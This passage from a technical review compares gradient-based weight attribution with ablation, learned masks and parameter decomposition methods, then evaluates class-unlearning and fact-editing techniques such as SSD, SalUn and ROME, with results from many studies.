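| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching that blocks one layer's gradient at a time | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | Main heads removed | 0.767 |
| Change in the effect of removing the head | Before and after removing the main heads | 0.941 |
| Change in the layer-blocking gradient score | Before and after removing the main heads | 0.938 |

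Gradients did almost as well as ablation when Gong and colleagues compared the gradients from before and after removing the main heads. The failure came from using gradients from the intact model alone. This is encouraging for single weights, because two sets of backward passes could score all of them, while repeating the ablations for every weight would take far too long. However, the method requires knowing which part of the model to remove. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40.

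Researchers disagree about whether backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent compensation is mostly the end of existing opposition. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues weakened these neurons' signal in steps and then reversed it, instead of deleting the neurons.

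As the signal weakened, the contributions of the later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested changed roughly in a straight line. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 such units, 68 clearly responded to the change, and 52 of those had been pushing against the main neurons' answer and pushed less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. On the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven pushed against the main heads' answer. Most of the evidence comes from the true-or-false task, for which they chose units by their links to words about truth and falsehood, so other kinds of backup may exist.

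The disagreement matters for gradient rankings because they use derivatives taken in the intact model. Backpropagation runs through the compensating units, so the derivative already includes compensation that grows in proportion to the lost signal, but it includes none from a backup that starts working only beyond some threshold.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found evidence that partly fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues. They removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to choosing the right name, and the rest of the model made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. About 0.32 of this came from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict and did so less after the removal. Another 0.51 came from other components, and most of the remainder came from the final normalisation layer. The 0.32 is clearly a release of existing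 opposition, but the 0.51 could be either kind of compensation.

Self-repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared how six versions of Pythia responded to losing heads that had directly contributed 0.5 to the margin. In the version with 410 million parameters, compensation slightly exceeded the loss. In the version with 12 billion, the margin still fell by about 0.38. A removal test can therefore make heads that contributed equally to the original prediction look unimportant in a small model and important in a large one.

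Holding other components at their original outputs while removing one separates its contribution from later compensation. When Gong and colleagues held the heads their method had identified as backups at their original outputs, removing the main heads sharply reduced the margin. If removing a highly ranked weight seems harmless, the same test would help show whether the ranking was wrong or the rest of the model had compensated.

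## Comparisons with methods that learn which weights matter

Methods that learn which weights matter repeatedly run the network with some weights removed, adjusting which ones they keep until the network's output is preserved. This measures the effect of removing many weights at once, which gradient methods can only estimate by extrapolating from the effect of small changes.

### Training a mask

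Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit and took the derivative with the gate fully open. Mask learning uses the same kind of gate but learns its value. Each component, such as a weight or an attention head, is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together. The masked network should still produce the desired output, while a penalty pushes as many gates as possible towards zero.

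A mask can find important weights that a derivative misses. In the earlier example of a main weight and its backup, gradient times weight is zero for both. With gates m₁ and m₂, the output is m₁ + m₂(1 − m₁), so the sparsest mask that keeps the output at 1 opens one gate and closes the other. This correctly shows that the output needs one of the two weights, but the choice between them is arbitrary, so a closed gate doesn't mean that the weight is useless.

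A mask shows which components are enough to produce an output, but these may not be the ones that the intact network depends on. In the worked example with two hidden units, three of the four output weights contribute 2, −1 and −1 to the margin, for a total of zero, and the fourth contributes 0.5. If every gate must be fully open or fully closed, the smallest mask that preserves the margin keeps only the fourth weight and leaves out the weight that contributes 2, which gradient times weight ranks first.

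### Splitting weights into parts

A mask over single weights also assumes that each weight has one job. A weight of 3 might instead contribute 2 to one mechanism and 1 to another. Parameter decomposition allows for this by writing the network's weights θ as a sum of parts,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each part has its own value for every weight in the network, and many of these values may be zero.

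*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It trains the parts to add up to the original weights, to be specialised enough that each input needs only a few of them, and to be simple, meaning that their matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, responds to one pattern in its inputs and produces one pattern in its outputs.

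APD uses gradients to decide which parts an input needs. The score of part c for input x is

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of ( Σ_i P_{c,i} · ∂f_o/∂θ_i )² ).

The inner sum estimates, to first order, how much output o would fall if the part were removed. If a part consists of a single weight at its full value, the sum is gradient times weight. APD then builds a network from only the highest-scoring parts, runs the input through it, and adjusts the parts to bring the output closer to the original.

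Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first kind compresses a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructs it. Few features are active at a time, so the network can store more features than it has hidden units, which is called superposition. Each feature has its own column of weights, and a correct decomposition would recover these columns. The average cosine similarity between the true and recovered columns, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998 with five features and two hidden units, and 0.996 with 40 features and ten hidden units. The recovered columns were too short, at 0.893 and 0.935 of their true length respectively.

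Another network used 50 hidden units to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x). APD found a part for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the parts at random but kept those for the active inputs, the output barely changed. When the removed half included those parts, the error rose sharply. Some parts also contributed slightly to a second function, and this became more common when the hidden units were spread over two layers.

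Gradient scores can therefore guide a search to roughly the right answer, at least in networks this simple. The test was forgiving because none of the networks has attention, so a saturated attention softmax could not distort the scores. Unlike a ranking from one backward pass, APD also keeps checking its choices by running the network on the selected parts alone, which gives it a chance to recover from a bad score.

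Braun and colleagues say that gradient scores become unreliable when, for example, the softmax is saturated. They suspect that first-order scores are one reason APD needs so much tuning, and suggest trying integrated gradients or learned masks instead.

### Replacing the gradient score with ablation

Later that year, three of the same researchers dropped the gradient score for several reasons, which they give in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). Each APD part takes as much memory as the whole network. Users have to guess in advance how many parts a typical input needs, and a wrong guess spoils the result. The researchers also describe gradient-based scores as "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance", and add that some attribution methods fail basic sanity checks.

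SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Small trained networks predict each part's importance g, from 0 to 1, for each input. During training, SPD multiplies every part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. The multiplier can therefore be anything from 0 to 1 for a part with an importance of 0, but is always 1 for a part with an importance of 1. A penalty pushes the predicted importances as low as possible without changing the output.

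The random numbers help detect weights that a simple mask misses because their contributions cancel. If the same rule were applied to the four output weights of the worked example, and the weights contributing 2, −1 and −1 all had an importance of 0, some random draws would remove the 2 and leave the other two, changing the margin from 0.5 to −1.5. The margin stays at 0.5 in every combination only if all four weights have an importance of 1. The rule doesn't determine whether the main weight or its backup matters, because if either has an importance of 1, the output stays at 1 whatever happens to the other.

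SPD recovered the columns of the feature-storing networks almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of 1.000 and lengths of 0.993 and 1.010 times the true ones. It also needed less tuning than APD. It succeeded on a version of these networks with an extra matrix in the middle, where APD had failed, and on a three-layer version of the function-computing network, where APD had struggled.

For the network that computes 100 functions, APD and SPD split the matrix leading out of the hidden units differently. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 rank-one parts that act together, in effect a single mechanism that all the functions share. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right, but they attribute APD's mistake to a badly chosen number of active parts, not to its gradients. SPD changed the shape of the parts, removed the need to choose that number and replaced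 the gradient score, so its better results don't show how much the gradients had harmed APD's results.

SPD still uses gradients for training, but it computes them in many partly ablated networks. A part's importance depends on whether ablating it changes the output.

### Adversarial ablation in a language model

Random ablation rarely finds the most damaging combination of parts to ablate. VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), therefore searches adversarially for the ablation of supposedly unimportant parts that does the most damage, then trains the decomposition to withstand it.

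VPD split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The average token needed 205 of these parts. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different kinds of ablation. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

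| Parts used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The selected parts produce mostly sensible text, but they lose much of what the model learned in the later stages of training. The decomposition also withstands only a limited adversarial search. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, but the result at 160 steps still shows that some combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts can ruin the output.

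One of Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies shows that a small mask can be misleading. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". A mask trained to preserve this prediction without an adversary kept only six parts. Some of them carry information about gender forward from "princess", and the others respond to the verb "lost". With just these parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, so they look like a complete explanation and a better predictor than the original model.

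The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose which of the remaining parts to ablate. The six parts can produce "her" when all the others are ablated, but they can't suppress the parts that favour other words. A mask trained against an adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability fell only to 0.443 under attack. A mask trained with random ablation kept 14 parts, and the probability again fell below 0.0005 under attack.

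Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace how the 150 parts influence each other. They multiply the derivative of one part's activation with respect to an earlier part's by the strength of the earlier part, while blocking routes through other parts. The strongest parts in the two leading pathways correspond almost exactly to the six parts of the small mask, so both methods find similar largest contributions. Someone who looked only at the top parts from either method would miss most of the parts that protect the prediction.

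The result is also relevant to tests that keep only the highest-ranked weights. For example, Hamblin and colleagues' 13-kernel circuit reproduced a filter's output when all the other kernels were removed, but it might not have done so if an unfavourable half of them had been kept.

### Decomposing the gradients themselves

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a different approach, L3D, which decomposes gradients. L3D pairs each input with a randomly chosen second one, measures how far apart the network's two outputs are, and differentiates this distance with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of directions, each specifying how much to change every weight, so that a few of them add up to approximately the gradient for any pair.

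L3D also did well on toy networks. In one, Chrisman and colleagues chose the coefficients through which each input contributed to all the outputs. The coefficients they read off from the learned directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a harder network, which squares each input, L3D found one direction per input but had a reconstruction error of 32%. Moving the weights along one of these directions mostly changed the matching output. Larger moves began to affect the other outputs, but much less, so the directions found from local gradients stayed useful over some distance.

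Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to one block of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, using 10,000 photographs and 100 directions. For each direction, they found the photographs it affected most and the class logits that it moved fastest on those photographs. If v is the direction and δ is the distance moved along it, the rate for class c is

∂z_c/∂δ = Σ_i v_i · ∂z_c/∂w_i.

This is a weighted sum of the class logit's sensitivities to individual weights, so it connects a group of weights to a class just as a single sensitivity connects one weight to it. Some directions responded to particular animal faces, and others to colours, backgrounds or objects.

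The evidence from the classifier is limited. Chrisman and colleagues show ten of their favourite directions, but found many of the full set harder to interpret. About 40% of the directions were never used. The researchers did not move or remove weights in the classifier, so they haven't shown that any prediction depends on these directions. The rates are also for logits, so they include shifts that all the classes share.

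### Whether gradients are accurate enough

Bushnaq and Sharkey co-wrote both the paper that builds on gradients and the one that abandons them, which were published about two months apart. In the first, they call it "somewhat surprising" that local gradients work reasonably well for attribution, and in the second, they describe them as often poor.

Chrisman and colleagues argue for using gradients because gradients have already proved useful in large networks. Attribution patching, for example, can find activations whose replacement changes a language model's output as intended. Steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a fixed direction, also keep working at strengths greater than those used to derive them. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this happens because large networks have many more weights than they need, which leaves the loss fairly smooth around the trained values.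 A training method that packed mechanisms together more tightly might remove this advantage. They also accept that the loss may curve too strongly in some directions for a local estimate to work.

The argument against using gradients is that they are known to fail in some cases, especially when attention is saturated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the same warning about its own use of gradients between parts, and adds that a gradient measured on one prompt may not describe how the parts interact in general.

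The two positions are compatible because they involve different standards. A score that is right for most components and badly wrong for a few can still rank them usefully, and the toy networks suggest that it often does. But it is not reliable enough to show that a particular weight is unnecessary, since the prediction may depend on a weight that the score missed.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, combine a mask with a ranking. Ordinary mask learning produces a selection of one size, so comparing different sizes means training again with a different penalty. Matryoshka Attribution, or MAttr, learns a single score for each component that has to work at every size. Each training step has four stages:

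1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn each score s into a gate σ(s + c), where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and c is chosen to make the gates add up to k.
3. Run the model, mixing each component's own activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt in the proportion set by its gate.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. With a budget of 2, c is 0 and the gates are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.53 and the gates are 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. Every gate value falls as the budget shrinks, but their order stays the same, so each smaller selection is contained in the larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

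The first step of training is closely related to integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so all the gates equal the same fraction t. With plain gradient descent, Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first update is approximately proportional to each component's value of

∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · a(t) dt

minus the average value over all components. Here a(t) is the gradient times the change in activation when every gate is at t, with its sign set so that helpful components score higher. This is integrated gradients with more weight on the middle of the path. An ordinary gradient score uses only t = 1, the intact model, which gets no weight at all here. After the first step the gates differ, and training moves on to combinations that the straight path never visits. The method also falls outside the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because its scores are neither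 complete nor linear.

Arora and colleagues tested MAttr on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of task and language model. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the margin between the right and wrong answers remains. It averages the result over different numbers of kept components. MAttr scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

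The lead is large, but a selection that exactly preserved the original margin at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often produce a much larger margin than the whole model, presumably because they leave out components that oppose the answer. The six-part mask for "her" outperformed its original model in the same way. The benchmark therefore favours methods that find components pushing towards an answer, although the intact model's prediction also depends on those pushing against it.

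Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a second measure, which checks whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one and counts small selections more heavily. On this measure, integrated gradients came much closer to standard MAttr and did slightly better for some types of component. MAttr overtook integrated gradients in a version that sampled small budgets more often.

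The rankings also show that the weaker gradient methods go wrong on MLP (feed-forward) blocks. Their rankings of these blocks differed from MAttr's, while their rankings of attention heads were similar. Single-component ablation matched MAttr on both, as did expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. The disagreement therefore depends on where researchers take gradients or how they pass them back through the network, not on the use of gradients itself. Kramár and colleagues found a different pattern, with the worst errors in queries and keys. The benchmark scores the output of a whole head, so the softmax inside that head doesn't affect its score.

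### A test on weights

The benchmark scores activations and doesn't directly evaluate weights. For weights, Arora and colleagues rebuilt a toy model of interference, the side effect of compression that Turner and colleagues studied in a small language model. The network maps 128 inputs to 128 outputs through a layer of 16 units, giving 16,384 virtual weights, one for each input-output pair. The researchers generated the training data from a known matrix of mostly zeros, so they knew which connections should exist and which were interference.

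The experimenters compared MAttr and expected gradients with simpler scores, such as the size of each virtual weight and how often its input and output are active together. Both methods did far better than the simpler scores. Expected gradients was the best at finding the true connections, and both methods came close to the best possible result at finding the weights whose individual removal raised the loss. MAttr did best when the experimenters kept only the top-ranked weights and removed the rest together. Some of the sets of weights it selected had a lower loss than the full network, because they left out interference.

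One of the losing scores multiplies each virtual weight by its input, counts the result as zero when the output unit is off, and averages over the data. In this network, this score is exactly gradient times weight for the output. It probably did badly because it measures how much a weight contributes to the output, whether or not the contribution is correct. The comparison therefore shows that ranking weights by contribution can differ greatly from ranking them by usefulness, but not that gradient times weight estimates contributions poorly.

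Arora and colleagues also ranked changes to the real weights of language models. They trained models further on narrow tasks, such as answering French questions in German, and scored each row of a weight matrix by how much its change contributed to the improvement. Applying only the top 0.1% of the changes to the original model recovered nearly all the improvement in loss on new examples. The baseline is the model before the extra training, so a weight that didn't change adds nothing to the score.

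## Tests that edit the selected weights

If a gradient ranking finds the weights behind a class, changing only those weights should change how the network classifies examples of that class without affecting the others. Researchers have tested this mainly through class forgetting, in which they edit a trained classifier to behave as if one class had never been in its training data. This is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to undo the effect of chosen training data without retraining the network from scratch. Researchers usually judge the edited network against one trained from scratch without the class.

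### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that the chosen weights are enough to control the class, but not that the network stored the class there, because many different edits can have the same effect. In the worked example with two hidden units, A leads B by 0.5. Lowering the weight from the first hidden unit to A by 0.25 removes this lead, and so does raising the weight from the same unit to B by 0.25 or giving B a bias of 0.5. The example has no biases, so its original prediction can't have relied on one.

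In a full-size classifier, too, lowering a class's last-layer bias far enough reduces accuracy on that class to zero without changing any other logit. An edit that removes one class and spares the rest is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better test also edits an equal number of random weights, as *Where do Models go Wrong?* did for its single-image updates, and checks whether editing the selected weights works better.

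### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, look for weights that matter much more for the class to be forgotten than for the data as a whole. They measure the importance of weight θ_i for a data set D by its average squared loss gradient:

F_i(D) = average over D of (∂L/∂θ_i)².

These averages are the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher information matrix. If the labels came from the network's own probabilities, these entries would equal the average second derivatives of the loss, which *Optimal Brain Damage* uses to score weights.

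Let D_f be the images of the class to be forgotten and D all the training data. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) changes a weight only if F_i(D_f) is more than α times F_i(D). It then multiplies the weight by

min(κ · F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1),

where α and κ are settings that the user chooses. With α = 10 and κ = 1, a weight that is 5 times as important for the class as for all the data stays the same, and one that is 20 times as important shrinks to a twentieth of its value. At these settings every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size, so the method is close to pruning.

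Rescaling a hidden unit changes the raw gradients but not the ratio, because it divides both squared gradients by the same number. SSD therefore selects the same weights and shrinks them by the same factor. But the scores still come from the loss, whose gradients are small on images the network fits well. If the network fits the forgotten class better than the others, that class's scores are low everywhere and few weights may pass the threshold.

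In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) present a later version that differentiates the length of the network's output vector instead of the loss, so it needs no labels. They report results competitive with those of other methods. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), this version also divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, which makes the layers easier to compare.

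The table gives the original method's results on CIFAR-100 for an 18-layer ResNet and a Vision Transformer.

| Class to forget | Network | Accuracy on that class, before and after | Accuracy on the other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | ResNet | 80.9%, 0% | 76.3%, 74.5% |
| Lamp | ResNet | 70.5%, 0% | 76.4%, 76.1% |
| Baby | ResNet | 72.5%, 0% | 76.4%, 44.1% |
| Rocket | Vision Transformer | 94.7%, 0% | 88.9%, 88.9% |
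| Lamp | Vision Transformer | 97.2%, 36.9% | 88.8%, 89.1% |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the ResNet's weights for the rocket class. Foster and colleagues did not compare this with shrinking a random 1.7%, but the other 99 classes serve as a partial control. Shrinking random weights would be unlikely to ruin one class and spare the rest, so the squared gradients evidently contain information about the class.

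The rocket result may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Foster and colleagues tuned α and κ on that class and one group of vehicles. With the same settings, removing "baby" lowered the ResNet's accuracy on the other classes by 32 percentage points. Losing all accuracy on CIFAR-100's boy, girl, man and woman classes would account for only about 4 of those points, so the selected weights must have been used for many other classes too. Raising α from 10 to 20 restored accuracy on the other classes to 73.0%, while accuracy on babies stayed at zero.

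Another test sorted the same photographs into 20 broad groups and removed babies from the group "people". A ResNet retrained without any photographs of babies still classified 80.0% of them as people, because it had learned from photographs of other people. After SSD, the figure was 8.9%. The edit had removed much more than the network had learned from the baby photographs.

### SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use the gradient to decide which weights may change and leave the size of the change to further training. They average the loss gradient over the images to be forgotten and build a mask:

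m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise,

where L_f is the average loss on those images. They usually set γ to the median, which selects half of the weights. They then give the images random wrong labels and continue training, updating only the selected weights. A second term in the training loss keeps the network accurate on the remaining images. Unlike SSD's ratio, this mask depends on the scale of the weights, and it does not check whether a weight matters just as much for other classes.

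Fan and colleagues removed one class from an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. SalUn reduced accuracy on that class's training images to 0.1%, while accuracy was 99.9% on the other training images and 94.6% on the test set. Training on random labels without a mask left accuracy on the forgotten class at 10.7%, with almost the same accuracy on the other training images and the test set. When the task was to forget a random tenth of the training images, adding the mask brought the results of four unlearning methods closer to those of retraining without those images.

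These comparisons don't show that the mask selects the right weights. Any mask limits how much the network can change, so a random one might help as much. Fan and colleagues also gave SalUn an extra setting to tune by searching for the best mask size as well as the best learning rate. They tried random masks in an image generator meant to forget airplanes, and the generator sometimes produced noise or spoiled pictures of other classes. However, they showed only sample pictures from this test, not measurements, and they did not report a random-mask comparison for class forgetting in classifiers.

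### Random masks work as well

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared updating the half of the weights that SalUn selects with updating a random half and updating all of them. They used SalUn's training method to remove ten classes each from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and repeated each removal with three random seeds. The training settings were otherwise identical.

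All three versions reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Habbati and colleagues then tested whether the class was still recognisable from the network's last hidden layer. They averaged the activations for five images of the forgotten class and checked how many of its other images were closer to this average than to the other classes' averages. The results for CIFAR-10 were almost the same with each mask.

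| Weights updated | Images of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn's half | 93.2% |
| Half with the largest squared gradients | 93.4% |
| Random half | 93.9% |
| All | 93.6% |
| None (network retrained without the class) | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-100 this measure was too noisy to compare the masks. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations gave steadier results. It recognised the forgotten class about equally well after all three kinds of update, with differences of at most 0.6 percentage points. In a smaller check on three CIFAR-10 classes, SalUn's masks and random masks also gave similar results when they selected only 10% of the weights.

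Habbati and colleagues first suspected that every mask works because the gradients are concentrated in the same place. On CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four blocks and its output layer account for about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class. But the figure for the remaining classes is about 95%, so the concentration is a general property of the network, and we can learn little from it about any one class.

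They then froze the last block and the output layer, where most of the gradient lies, and updated only the other 24.8% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. This is strong evidence that a successful edit does not prove which weights drive the prediction, since editing other weights also works. The choice of layers did affect how the network arranged the forgotten images internally. On CIFAR-100, the test with five images recovered 59.0% of the forgotten images after an update to the early layers alone, compared with 25.5% after SalUn.

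Habbati and colleagues also argue that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it is meant to remove, but their numbers don't support this. On CIFAR-10, the masks for two different classes shared about 57% of their weights, only slightly more than the 50% that two random masks would share. It is unclear whether the masks differ because of the classes or just because of noise in the gradients. Comparing masks made from two halves of the same class's images would help settle this.

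One version of the experiment used squared gradients to choose half the weights for further training. Unlike SSD, it didn't compare them with squared gradients on other data or shrink any weights, so the experiment doesn't test SSD itself. The choice of weights matters more in SSD because it selects far fewer weights and does no training to repair the damage.

A mask may also matter more when nothing else protects the other classes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) added SalUn's mask to another unlearning method, AMUN. The mask improved the results when AMUN could not train on the remaining data, but made little difference when it could. Habbati and colleagues trained on the remaining data in every version, which may be why their masks made no difference.

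Other rules for choosing weights can also work. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) updates the weights along which the loss curves least. This is meant to approximate an update based on second derivatives, which moves a weight further when the curvature is low. Since large squared gradients tend to indicate high curvature, this rule may choose very different weights from SalUn.

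### Damage to similar images

Average accuracy on the remaining classes can hide damage to the images most similar to the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) compared unlearned networks with retrained ones image by image. Random labelling, the method SalUn builds on, produced larger differences on images closer to the forgotten set, even when training also included the remaining data. A random label such as "truck" for a photograph of a cat contradicts what the network would predict from similar photographs, and the error spreads to those photographs through shared features. Labels based on the forgotten images' nearest remaining neighbours brought the results much closer to those of retraining.

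The damage an edit does also depends on the network. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on the same data, varying only the model. With all three methods, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain. An edit can therefore harm other classes even if the ranking is accurate, because the weights that matter most for one class may also matter for others.

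### Locating and editing facts in language models

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares where a fact seems to be located in a language model with where editing works best. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", this method adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which makes the right answer unlikely. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

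Hase and colleagues then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes a single feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

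ROME's success rate averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful when success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to class forgetting. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. Locating facts by setting activations to zero, a form of ablation, predicted no better where editing would work.

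They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from another. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which may differ from where an edit can change the answer. A successful edit therefore need not confirm that tracing found the right place.

The results don't show that gradients for weights would fail in the same way. Causal tracing restores activations across several layers, while a weight's sensitivity directly predicts the effect of a small edit to it, though not necessarily of the larger edits needed to replace a fact. The warning about using edits to confirm a location still applies, because it doesn't depend on how researchers found the location. One example is the ResNets that forgot a class through changes to their early layers.

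Later work extended the finding to individual parameters. According to *LACUNA* (2026), experiments published in 2025 found that success at unlearning and editing was not causally related to targeting the parameters chosen by localization methods. *LACUNA* points out that testing one localization method against another is circular, because both could be wrong. Its solution is to decide which parameters will hold certain knowledge before the model learns it, so researchers can check a method's selection against a known answer.

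The location of an edit may still affect how thorough it is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers where a model looks up a fact instead of those that later turn it into an answer. If the fact remains in the model's activations, someone may be able to extract it with a different prompt.

### Choosing layers with gradients

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested whether the best layer to edit differs from fact to fact. They used a newer version of ROME to try every layer for each fact in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Editing the same layer for every fact in a data set usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On one set of facts in GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 0.987 and the individually chosen layers scored 1.000. On a set of biographies, the fixed layer scored 0.826 and the individually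 chosen layers 0.890, while the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 0.689.

Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, so Datta and colleagues developed Layer Gradient Analysis to estimate the best layer to edit without making any edits. It uses each layer's gradients for the old answer and the new one, and combines the results over a sample of facts. They report that it chose better layers than causal tracing or SaLEM, an earlier gradient method, and took much less computation.

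Gradients can therefore help find a good place to edit, even if causal tracing can't. But the best layer was largely the same for different facts, and layers chosen on one data set also worked well on others. This suggests the method finds layers that are generally easy to edit, not where a model stores a particular fact.
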